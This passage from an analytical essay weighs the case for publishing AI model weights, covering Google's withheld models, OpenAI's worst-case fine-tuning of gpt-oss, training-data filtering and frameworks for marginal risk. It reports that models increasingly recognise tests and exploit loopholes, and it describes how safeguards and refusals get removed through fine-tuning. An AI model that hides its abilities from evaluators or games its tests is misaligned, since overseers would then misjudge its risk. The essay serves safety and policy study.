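| 137 billion, before fine-tuning | 88.0 | 57.9 | 80.2 |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned for quality and safety | 94.6 | 67.9 | 92.8 |
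| 137 billion, also fine-tuned to look things up | 95.2 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

Making LaMDA larger hardly improved its safety, but fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe responses from 12% to 4.8%. Ordinary users would probably have seen fewer, because the test used conversations in which people were trying to cause trouble. More than a quarter of LaMDA's factual responses still lacked support. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that the model remained far below crowdworkers in both safety and factual support, even though the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to do especially well.

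Part of LaMDA's safety came from a step that discarded unsafe drafts of its replies. Google could enforce this step on its own service, but someone with the weights could have removed it, as users did with Stable Diffusion's safety filter. The model would still have kept some of the safety improvement, because Google had also fine-tuned it on conversations that the model itself had rated as safe and sensible.

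The researchers called LaMDA a recipe that Google could eventually use to make versions for particular products. They did not discuss whether outsiders should have the model.

### PaLM

Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on 4 April 2022. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that it beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks. Given eight worked examples with reasoning, it solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, close to the 60% average for children aged nine to twelve. PaLM could also explain new jokes. A version with extra training on Python code fixed 82.1% of a set of C programs that would not compile, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier system.

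Google also tested PaLM on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 150 language tasks. PaLM's average score on 58 of them rose steadily with model size, but its scores on some individual tasks rose abruptly. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes a set of 21 hard BIG-bench tasks, including some on which PaLM's score hardly changed between 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and then jumped at 540 billion.

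Such jumps matter most to a developer deciding whether to train a larger model, because tests of the smaller one do little to predict them. They are less of a problem for release decisions, since the developer can test the larger model first.

The same paper reports that training PaLM slightly further, with about 0.1% more computing power, raised its average score on the 21 tasks from 64.3 to 67.7. Its score on a task about following directions rose from 55.3, not far above guessing, to 67.0, but its score on a task about putting things in logical order fell from 92.3 to 86.5. If Google had published PaLM's weights, other well-equipped laboratories could have trained the model further in the same way.

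Size was also an unreliable guide to ability across different models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 14 BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA and GPT-3 did about as well as guessing, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, less than half their size, did better. This weakens EleutherAI's informal rule that a developer may publish a model once people have used larger ones without serious harm, because a smaller model with better training may have abilities that the larger ones lacked.

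Narang and Chowdhery wrote that the PaLM paper contained a model card, an analysis of bias and other risks, and information on intended use. They added that developers would need to study each task and setting to judge possible harms, and that work on safeguards against malicious use was continuing. They did not mention release or explain why Google was keeping PaLM private, so it would be a guess to treat these reasons for care in building products as Google's reasons for withholding the weights.

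### Imagen

Google announced the image generator Imagen in May 2022 and gave explicit reasons for withholding it. Imagen's text encoder came from T5, a language model whose weights Google had already published. A diffusion network with 2 billion parameters generates a 64 × 64 pixel image, and two smaller networks enlarge it to 1,024 × 1,024.

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) compared Imagen with other generators on 200 prompts, some taken from earlier papers and from Reddit. People preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL-E 2 and of the latent diffusion model from which Stable Diffusion developed. When raters compared Imagen's pictures with real photographs, they judged Imagen's more realistic about 39% of the time, where 50% would mean the two looked equally real.

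The researchers gave three main grounds for their decision:

- **Misuse.** People could use image generators for harassment and misinformation. For this reason, and because of concerns about bias and exclusion, the team released neither code nor a public demonstration.
- **Training data.** About 400 million of Imagen's 860 million training pictures came from LAION-400M, a predecessor of the collection behind Stable Diffusion. An outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in it. Google had filtered only part of its training data.
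- **Bias.** In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when it drew people at work. It was also worse at drawing people than other subjects.

Saharia and colleagues called the tests for bias preliminary and left detailed analysis to later work, partly because few methods existed for measuring bias in image generators. They also promised to explore a framework for "responsible externalization" that would weigh the value of outside auditing against the risks of unrestricted access. Google Research's project page, *Imagen*, said Google would not release the model for public use "without further safeguards in place".

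### Whether Google used the irreversibility argument

Google came closest to the irreversibility argument when the Imagen team referred to "the risks of unrestricted open-access". The team based its decision on foreseeable misuse and faults it had already found. It did not point out that downloaded weights cannot be recalled, or argue that someone might later find a harmful ability that its tests had missed.

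Google refused to offer a demonstration of Imagen, although it could have closed one as soon as it caused trouble, as Meta did with Galactica's. The argument that released weights cannot be recalled supports offering a demonstration or an API instead of a download, but it is not a reason to refuse all three. Google went further because it considered Imagen unsuitable for public use in any form.

The LaMDA researchers provided evidence for one premise of the argument. They warned that most of the people who tried to provoke the model found common problems but not rare ones, and that rare errors could have severe consequences. They recommended larger and continuous testing by a more varied group. But they drew no conclusion about publishing weights, and rare errors are also a risk in hosted products.

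Google released the weights of UL2, a language model with 20 billion parameters, and Flan-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models with up to 11 billion, in 2022, so it had no general rule against publishing weights. These models were much smaller than LaMDA and PaLM, but size does not explain why Google withheld Imagen, which was smaller than UL2. Google may have thought that image generators posed a greater risk to the public and to its reputation, because they could produce fake photographs and their faults were obvious.

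### Reputation

Google had been refusing to release chatbots since well before the LaMDA paper. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023 carried by Fox Business, describes how two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, tried to get the company to give outside researchers access to their chatbot, build it into the Google Assistant, and later offer a public demonstration. Executives refused, at least once because the chatbot did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards.

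According to the same report, years of controversy had made executives wary of what a public demonstration might do to Google's reputation and its search-advertising business. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into supporting Hitler. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered releasing a version of it in May 2022 but decided against it when his views caused internal controversy.

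At a Google staff meeting in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, given how long LaMDA had existed. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur, which cited CNBC. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* gives a similar account. The same month, James Manyika, a senior vice president, spoke publicly of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges", as Curry (2022) reported in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*.

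Concern about harm is hard to separate from concern about reputation, because a chatbot that insults people or gives dangerous advice harms its users and damages the company's reputation. But a company worried only about harm would wait until it had fixed the faults, while one worried about its reputation could become more willing to release its own chatbot once the public had welcomed a rival's flawed product.

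Google, which had withheld LaMDA, announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google said it often reassessed the conditions for releasing products and, because there was so much excitement, wanted testers to have Bard even if it was imperfect. Google also said LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, so competition was probably not the only reason for the change.

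### Commercial advantage and departing staff

Google also had a commercial reason to keep the weights private. Competitors could have built products on them, and a chatbot that answers questions directly might draw people away from the search pages where Google sells advertisements. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022.

The evidence that Google withheld the weights mainly to protect its commercial advantage is mostly indirect. The Journal's sources described a general fear for the advertising business, and Google did not publicly give commercial advantage as its reason. Google also published more about its methods than a company mainly concerned with secrecy would have. The LaMDA paper, for example, describes the network's layers, the mixture of training data and the fine-tuning in enough detail to help a rich rival build something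 similar.

De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to found Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play characters. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and bring Shazeer back. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had been too timid about releasing AI applications, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Shazeer left again for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

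The departures show that people who knew LaMDA well found Google too cautious, and that Google lost staff because of its caution. They do not show that Google should have published the weights, because the requests the Journal described were for access that Google would have controlled.

### AI Test Kitchen, Bard and paid access

Google first let consumers try a limited version of LaMDA in August 2022, through an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to an article on the blog Kowatek. The app initially offered a few narrow activities, including one that kept the conversation on dogs. Bard, which was based partly on LaMDA, opened to the public in the United States and Britain in March 2023.

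Bard still invented answers, a fault that the LaMDA researchers had measured. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview that this was "expected" and that nobody in the field had solved the problem, as Murray (2023) reported in Fortune. Google had added a button that let users check an answer with an ordinary search.

Google also started selling access to its models in 2023. Developers could use PaLM, and soon PaLM 2, through an API, and Google Cloud customers could generate images with Imagen. Google retired the PaLM API for developers in 2024 in favour of its newer Gemini models.

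### Gemma

In February 2024 Google released the first Gemma models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, for anyone to download. Google built them with the same research and technology as Gemini, but kept the larger Gemini models on its own computers. The licence allowed commercial use and forbade a list of harmful uses.

Google did not address irreversibility directly until its technical report on the first Gemma models, in which it acknowledged that the release could not be undone and that the harms of open models were not yet well defined. It still expected a net benefit, given its safety tests and precautions, and judged models this small safe enough to publish. It said that it would keep its precautions in proportion to the risk.

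Google has since become less restrictive. On 2 April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which forbids no uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, argued that open technology benefits the company, its users and the world, and that collaboration and rigorous testing work better than isolated improvements. The launch announcement on its developer forum, Google's *Gemma 4*, describes the models as complementing Gemini. Google can therefore attract developers with free models while still charging for its strongest ones.

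Farabet and Lacombe (2026) write in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Google's goal for Gemma is to let developers build responsible applications anywhere, including on their own devices. They announced in August that people had downloaded Gemma models more than a billion times. TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* notes that Google has not explained how it counted the downloads.

Newer versions serve particular purposes. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented a model for laptops in June. EmbeddingGemma 2, which Google released in October, turns several kinds of data into numbers that a program can compare. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026) recommends it for uses where privacy matters. CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs, followed at the start of December (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model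 for Cell Drug Response*). People with private medical data have good reason to want a model that runs on their own computer.

### What withholding preserved

Google's control over its models proved useful in February 2024, when Gemini's image feature, which used a later version of Imagen, produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people to try to correct the kind of bias that Saharia and colleagues had found in the first Imagen. Within days, the company stopped the feature from generating pictures of people, and it restored this ability about six months later with a newer model. If Google had published the weights, anyone could have kept using the faulty version.

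This fault was embarrassing but not dangerous, and Google had missed it before launch. The same control would have worked for a more serious fault. Google could also change the threshold at which LaMDA discarded a response as unsafe, or limit a chatbot to one subject, without asking users to download anything.

A company could let the public use a model and still control it. In February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after users reported disturbing replies. Google could not learn about faults from the public and correct them in this way in early 2022, when only its staff and hired testers were using LaMDA.

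### What withholding cost

The main drawback of withholding the models was that outsiders could not check what Google said about them. When Lemoine published his conversations with LaMDA in 2022 and claimed that it was sentient, Google replied that his concerns lacked merit. Other researchers could read the conversations but could not repeat them, vary the questions or examine the network. With access, they could have tested how easily LaMDA could be led to say it was not sentient, although this would not have settled what sentience is.

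Lack of access also limited more ordinary research. Meta could not use PaLM, so it relied on Google's figures when comparing OPT-175B's toxicity with PaLM's. Outsiders could not measure the biases that the Imagen team had described only in general terms. The researchers who recovered training pictures from Imagen included Google staff, whereas anyone with a suitable computer could run the same test on Stable Diffusion. Paid access later let customers test the models' output, but not inspect their weights or training data.

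Retiring a model also makes earlier research harder to reproduce. A researcher who published results from the PaLM API in 2023 can no longer rerun the experiment there, but anyone with the hardware can still run the version of BLOOM released in July 2022.

The earlier calculation can include these costs. Let *c* be the benefit people get in the first period from a paper alone, which is less than *a*, the benefit of an API. Withholding the model for one period and then publishing it, unless a harmful ability has come to light, is better than publishing at once when

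***pq*((1 − *r*)*h* − *b*) > *b* − *c*.**

Suppose *c* is 2 and the other invented values stay the same. The condition becomes 9.5*q* > 8, so Google would need at least an 84% chance of finding a harmful ability during the delay. With an API, where the benefit *a* was 6, a 42% chance was enough. A developer that publishes only a paper is also likely to have a lower *q*, because fewer people try the model.

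The calculation wrongly assumes that an API does no harm, since the chatbot broke a safety rule in one of 21 responses to provocation. But Google could have limited that harm by giving only a few hundred outside researchers supervised access. De Freitas and Shazeer had asked for something like this by 2021, and it would have let Google learn more about LaMDA while still being able to shut it off.

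## Testing for hidden abilities before weights are released

In the worked example, a short delay was better than publishing at once only if *q*, the chance that waiting reveals a harmful ability, was above about 0.42. Developers can raise *q* by testing more thoroughly. They can also try to limit the damage from whatever they miss by training the model so that dangerous abilities are absent or hard to add.

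### What developers tested in 2022

Before their 2022 releases, Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI mostly ran standard benchmarks, with some tests for bias and toxicity, and Stability AI relied on its hosted test.

None of the four appears to have fine-tuned its model for a harmful use before release to see how capable it could become, although researchers working with OpenAI had already fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda in 2019. For abilities that depend on further training, *q* was therefore close to zero in 2022.

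### Why a failed test proves little

Test results are only a lower bound on what a model can do, partly because people may later find better ways to bring out its abilities than the developer tried.

A model may fail a test because it refuses to answer. The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. A copy that OpenAI trained further scored above the level of human experts.

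Chance matters too. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss-120b 30 attempts at each of several simulated attacks on computer networks, and every attempt failed. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is *u*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *u*)³⁰,

which drops below 5% only when *u* is above about 9.5%. Thirty failures are thus compatible with a model that succeeds once in every 12 attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

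Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

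The researchers first made a version that almost never refused a request. They then trained one copy for biology, using a web browser and expert material, and another for cybersecurity, using a computer terminal and 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with OpenAI's "High" danger threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

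The table compares the biology version's performance with that of people with doctorates and laboratory experience, as reported in the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (80th percentile of experts) | Higher |
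| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Lower |

The model was better at answering questions than at working out why an experiment had failed, even though the researchers had built training data specifically to address that weakness. In the paper's results, it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on the know-how questions and did worse on the other biology tests. In the model card, o3 is slightly ahead on the know-how questions too. The paper's figures come from a version of the model from shortly before release, so they are not exactly comparable with the model card's.

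OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model.

Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. None of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of them. It usually failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and extra hacking practice did little to correct these.

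### How OpenAI decided

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. The company also asked whether the release would make open models significantly more dangerous in biology. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the rival models, so they probably underestimated those models' abilities and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss would add.

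OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through the work, and their scores strengthened the case for release. OpenAI's finding about marginal risk therefore depended partly on when it made the comparison. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because small increases can add up over many releases.

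OpenAI made the final decision about its own product, but it invited criticism of the method. SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it added a new laboratory test because material from the older one might have been in the training data. It declined to use a stronger scaffold (the program built around the model) in every test.

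OpenAI's test was much more informative than the tests of 2022, and it remained unusual. In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it towards harm before release.

### What the test could not cover

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have brought out the model's full ability. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. They also did not repeat the initial training with the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. Doing so might have added knowledge that their fine-tuning could not.

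More fundamentally, OpenAI's researchers could use only the techniques of 2025. As the earlier experiments with prompts showed, an untried technique can greatly change a model's score. The researchers also fine-tuned the model for only two subjects. They tested a third, AI's ability to improve itself, without fine-tuning because they thought it would make little difference.

These two limits combine. Suppose 70% of a model's possible harmful abilities lie in the subjects a developer tests, and today's techniques would bring out 60% of those. Then

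*q* = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42,

which is almost exactly the break-even value in the worked example. These percentages are invented, like the other values there. To estimate the real ones, researchers would have to compare developers' tests of many models with what people later got the same models to do.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Governments can also test a model before its weights are released. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, a release that became politically controversial. On 23 July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

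The test measured how far a model could get towards exploiting each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at such tasks in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, but the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

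The institutes also gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven. The network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and nothing happened if the model set off an alarm.

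The model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which shows how much a result can depend on the number of attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, the institutes had a 35% chance of seeing it fail all ten times. In that case, they would have had no direct evidence that it could attack a small, poorly defended network from start to finish.

The assessment was independent of the developer and told defenders roughly what to expect, but it was much narrower than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. UK AISI and CAISI covered only cybersecurity, ran a limited selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and reported no fine-tuning. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals did not hide its abilities, but the results are still a lower bound on what people could do with the weights. The report came four days before the planned release, which left little time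 to act on the findings.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Another approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

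The researchers filtered the text in two stages. First, a program searched for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of the training documents passed this check. A small neural network then classified the rest, and the researchers removed those it labeled dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They also tried a stricter filter that removed every document flagged in the first stage, about 8% of the main training collection.

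They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original test measured knowledge poorly, because always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing the options together. In that second format, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

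The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the post-training methods.

Filtering had clear limits:

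- A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Another safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.
- Filtering did not reliably prevent toxic text or make models refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies.
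- The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology. This did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their own fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the computing power needed would not stop a serious attacker. They think good training data would be harder to get. The data and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

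### Later results on filtering

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained on the full amount. This may reflect the limits of halving more than the limits of filtering in general, since a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain.

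Filtering may work better when it removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is promising, but the models were still tiny by current standards.

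Developers of biological models also rely on filtering their training data. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), other researchers have since shown that further training can improve some of the abilities Evo 2's makers wanted to limit. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it is hard to say how much protection the filter gave.

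Filtering is useful when weights cannot be recalled, because it takes effect before release and carries over to every copy. The developer does not have to predict exactly what people will do with a subject, but still has to choose in advance which subjects to filter, so filtering can miss dangers the developer did not foresee, much as testing can. It also removes useful knowledge that overlaps with harmful knowledge. A model trained without material on attacking software, for instance, is of little help in defending it.

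In the worked example, a filter that did not make the model less useful would have to prevent about 55% of the harm to justify immediate release, as would a licence. Existing experiments do not show whether filtering achieves this, because they measure how much extra effort an attacker needs, and some attackers will make that effort.

### Training for resistance to tampering

Researchers have also tried to protect models that have already learned dangerous material. Some train a model to "unlearn" the material, and others train it so that harmful fine-tuning is slow or damages the model's other abilities.

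Casper and colleagues found that even the best of these methods last for only several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. Their developers often report that the models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) similarly concluded that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature".

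A newer approach starts earlier, during initial training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model throughout this stage to do worse on such text. Bringing a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at other text, although this trade-off improved in larger models. No one has yet shown that the method works on a large model or a dangerous subject.

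### Current recommendations

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 calls worst-case testing under harmful fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". It also recommends:

- giving auditors full access to the weights
- comparing the model with existing open and closed ones
- repeating the relevant tests after any important change to the model, its tools or the form of release.

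Tse and colleagues ask developers to assume that an attacker will be well resourced, even if most users are not. One expert team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for anyone to download.

They describe this kind of testing as giving an upper bound on what an attacker could do, which is too optimistic. O'Brien and colleagues, who tested their own models this way, say such tests can establish only a lower bound for the worst case, because a different attack might work better. The framework sets lower danger thresholds for open-weight models, which partly allows for this uncertainty, and then sorts models into three zones.

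| Zone | Risk | Recommended decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if people alter the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

Developers assign a model to a zone by what the framework calls a holistic judgement, which leaves them considerable discretion. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, helped write the framework and has an interest in rules that let it keep publishing weights. If a model moves into the red zone after release, the framework can suggest only measures that others, such as hosting sites, would take.

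Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of the staged approach. Because of the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let approved security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. Such a delay raises *q* most if the partners can fine-tune the model. If they can only prompt it, they will miss the same kinds of ability that Stability AI's hosted test missed in 2022.

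## Whether withholding one model changes what others can do

The irreversibility argument assumes that a developer prevents some harm by keeping its weights private. If somebody else will soon publish a similar model, most of that harm happens anyway, and people go without the first model for little gain. EleutherAI made this argument before it released GPT-NeoX-20B. In the worked example, *r* is the share of the harm that would happen without the release, and publishing at once is the better choice when *r* is above 0.55.

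### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how much risk open models add. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
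4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with web search, older software or closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checks seven earlier studies of misuse against its steps for assessing the risk that open models add, and finds six of them incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but on its own it does not show that open models increase it.

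Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two examples themselves, one mainly about text models and one about image models.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of celebrities or people they know |
| Existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools and need only one flaw | People have long used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
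| Existing defences | Defenders use similar tools, pay for reports of flaws and protect systems in layers | Websites can remove the images, but the software is widespread |
| Added risk | No known case of success with an open model | Anyone can use a model fine-tuned on a particular person, and people have suffered real harm |
| Ease of defence | Models also help defenders, who know their own systems better | Nobody can stop general image models from spreading, but websites can act against specialised ones |
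| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing existing models, whatever safeguards later ones have |

They judged the marginal risk to be low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images.

The first judgement dates from February 2024, and much better models have since appeared. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. This was an experiment and not a crime, but it means that nobody can rely on the 2024 result today, and that estimates of marginal risk need to be dated.

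The second example shows a problem with the reply. Since nobody can recall Stable Diffusion, a similar image generator published later adds little risk of this kind. One irreversible release therefore raises *r* for every later developer, and each can truthfully report a low marginal risk.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for "unknown unknowns", which the irreversibility argument is mainly about. The reply can still apply to unknown harms if the rival's model has the same hidden ability. But two models with similar test scores may have learned from different data, so one could have a dangerous ability that the other lacks.

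### How long open equivalents took

The closed models of 2020 to 2022 are a test of how quickly others catch up. The table shows the time from each closed model's first announcement to the publication of weights that performed about as well.

| Closed model | Announced | Comparable weights | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OPT-175B (gated), May 2022; BLOOM, July 2022 | 23 to 25 months |
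| PaLM | April 2022 | LLaMA (gated, then leaked), February 2023; Llama 2, July 2023 | 11 to 15 months |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August to October 2022 | 4 to 6 months |
| Imagen | May 2022 | DeepFloyd IF, April 2023 | 11 months |

The evidence on GPT-3 comes from the developers of the open models. OPT-175B's average score was close to GPT-3's on Meta's 14 tests. BigScience's paper on BLOOM reports that the model roughly matched the original GPT-3 on HELM, a broad set of English tests from Stanford University. By then OpenAI had improved GPT-3 by training it to follow instructions, so the open models had caught up with a two-year-old version.

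The largest LLaMA model scored 63.4% on the exam questions in MMLU, compared with 69.3% for PaLM, though Touvron and colleagues called the two models competitive. Llama 2 came closer to PaLM, with 68.9% according to Meta's paper on the model. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, likewise calls Llama 2 the first open model to approach the best models of the time.

Image generators are harder to compare. Researchers often use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real photographs, with lower scores being better. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists scores of 10.39 for DALL-E 2, 9.62 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 7.27 for Imagen. By this measure Stable Diffusion, which came out only three months after Imagen's paper, had caught up with DALL-E 2 but not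 with Imagen. DeepFloyd IF, which a laboratory at Stability AI released for research, scored 6.66. FID is crude because it doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt.

These delays are long enough to matter. Google's decision to withhold PaLM and Imagen kept models of that quality from people who lacked the developer's permission for about a year. The delay was much shorter for models of Stable Diffusion's quality.

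### Who would have published instead

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how long it will be before somebody else publishes similar ones. OPT-175B is the clearest example. BigScience was already training BLOOM, so if Meta had kept OPT-175B entirely private, outsiders would have waited only ten weeks longer for a model of roughly the same ability.

Llama 2 is a similar case. In September 2023, seven weeks after its release, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon 180B, which slightly outscored it on MMLU. It is unclear, however, who would have replaced Stable Diffusion. Stability AI also released DeepFloyd IF, so that model is little evidence of what others would have done if the company had withheld Stable Diffusion.

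The delay can be turned into a rough value for *r*. Suppose that harm would occur at a steady rate over a period of *T* months and that someone else publishes a similar model after *L* months. Withholding then prevents only the harm of the first *L* months, so

*r* = 1 − *L*/*T*.

If *T* is 24 months, BLOOM's arrival after ten weeks gives an *r* of about 0.9 for OPT-175B. With the worked example's other invented values, waiting is better only if *L* is more than 45% of *T*, or about 11 months. On these assumptions, EleutherAI's reply was a good argument for releasing OPT-175B. It was weaker for anyone who could have published a model as good as PaLM or Imagen in the spring of 2022.

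### What people can do with a delay

The formula counts every month of harm equally, whenever it occurs. If people are improving their defences, harm is worst in the first months after a new ability appears, and that is the harm that withholding prevents.

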